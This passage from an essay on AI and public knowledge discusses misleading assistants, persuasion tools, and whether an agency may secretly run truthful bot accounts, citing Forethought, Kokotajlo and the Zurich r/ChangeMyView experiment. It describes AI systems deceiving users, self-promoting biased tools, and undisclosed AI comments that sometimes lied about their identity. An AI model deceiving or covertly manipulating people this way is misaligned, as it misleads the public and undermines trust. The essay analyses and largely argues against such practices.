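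A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose people use either an honest assistant or a misleading one, and each year everyone asks three random people which they use and copies the majority. If a share *x* uses the honest one this year, the share next year is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Whichever assistant starts with a majority, even a small one, ends up with nearly all the users. If the honest assistant starts at 60%, its share rises to 65%, 72% and 80% in the first three years, and reaches about 97% after five. If it starts at 40%, its share falls to about 3% over the same five years.

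But if one person in five independently checks the assistants' answers each year and chooses the honest assistant, its share rises from 40% to about 93% in five years. People keep relying on a dishonest assistant only if few of them can find out that its answers are wrong.

Forethought accepts that bad cycles have limits, because spreading distortion has required many willing helpers and people adapt to new kinds of deception. It fears that AI will replace the helpers and change things faster than people can adapt. Both fears are reasonable, but so far they rest more on historical analogies than on measurements of AI's effects.

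Investing early could also backfire. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects AI to do increasingly more of the work of building these tools, so that anyone with enough computing power can build a strong one quickly. The difficulty will then be getting people to trust the right tools. A mediocre or biased tool that arrives first could keep its users by recommending itself. Forethought considers this the central danger for tools that track misinformation, and recommends opening them to outside audit. It is less worried about forecasting tools, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened.

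### Could persuasion tools improve faster?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that AI might strengthen persuasion more than the defences against it. An AI system can learn from millions of conversations and keep improving, whereas earlier propagandists learned slowly from noisy evidence. The largest movements would have the most money and data, so they would get the best tools. Kokotajlo also doubted that truth would win if every side had powerful software for making arguments, since it hadn't won after two decades of the internet.

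Kokotajlo describes the essay as speculation. He expected defences to improve too, and the overall decline to be real but not massive. Later evidence supports part of the argument, since AI now persuades people in conversation better than champion debaters do. But getting people into these conversations is still hard, and most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

Kokotajlo's point about feedback has held up best. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) observes that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. An attacker can train a model on changes in opinion alone, while a defender also needs to know the right answer. This puts defenders at a disadvantage on questions that are hard to settle. The disadvantage is much smaller on questions about voting deadlines or published trial results,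 where defenders can train a model for accuracy as easily as attackers can train one for persuasion.

Early money for defence is probably best spent in areas where people can check the results, and on signatures and credentials, which don't depend on winning an argument. Forethought similarly argues that provenance tracing is inherently better for defence because provenance is hard to fake.

### May a defender run hidden bots that tell the truth?

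Suppose the agency gives up on labels and credentials, and instead creates and secretly runs ten thousand accounts. The accounts have ordinary names, never claim to be parents, and post only accurate statements about the fertility studies.

The argument for the bots is that they produce good results. If they lead to 5,000 more vaccinations, some girls will avoid cancer, and no parent will have read a false sentence. But someone who cares only about results also has to count the wider harms. If every honest organisation used such bots, nobody could learn anything from what ordinary people seemed to be saying online.

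The argument from respect for judgement is that parents are entitled to know what kind of evidence they are looking at. Tarsney's definition of deception helps here because it applies to one question at a time. The bots are honest about the vaccine's safety, since they move a parent towards the belief she would endorse if she had all the information. But they deceive her about how many people are speaking up for the vaccine, since they move her away from the belief she would endorse about that. Tarsney also rejects AI systems that mislead people for their own good, because this would let the people who build the systems decide what everyone else should believe.

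The practical argument against using the bots is that people may find out. Suppose exposure would reduce trust in the agency so much that 30,000 fewer girls were vaccinated. The bots would then be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below one in six. Even a 4% chance each month amounts to a 39% chance over a year.

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView shows how people can react when they learn that AI has secretly been used to persuade them. Over about four months, its researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, although the forum's rules required people to disclose AI use. They argued that the study was important and that telling users would have made it impossible. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. Some of the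 accounts lied about who they were, so the case doesn't isolate how people react to undisclosed AI that tells the truth. But users also objected to being experimented on without their consent, and they would have had the same complaint about accounts that told only the truth.

The agency would also gain little from secrecy. In the experiment on policy messages, labelling a message as AI-generated did not change how persuasive it was. An openly labelled account could therefore post the same studies with much the same effect. It would lose only the impression that thousands of independent people agreed, which is what deceives parents.

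Secrecy is easier to justify when a dissident's government would jail her for publishing accurate casualty figures. But she needs only one anonymous account to protect herself. Ten thousand accounts would make her no safer and would mislead readers about how many people were speaking.
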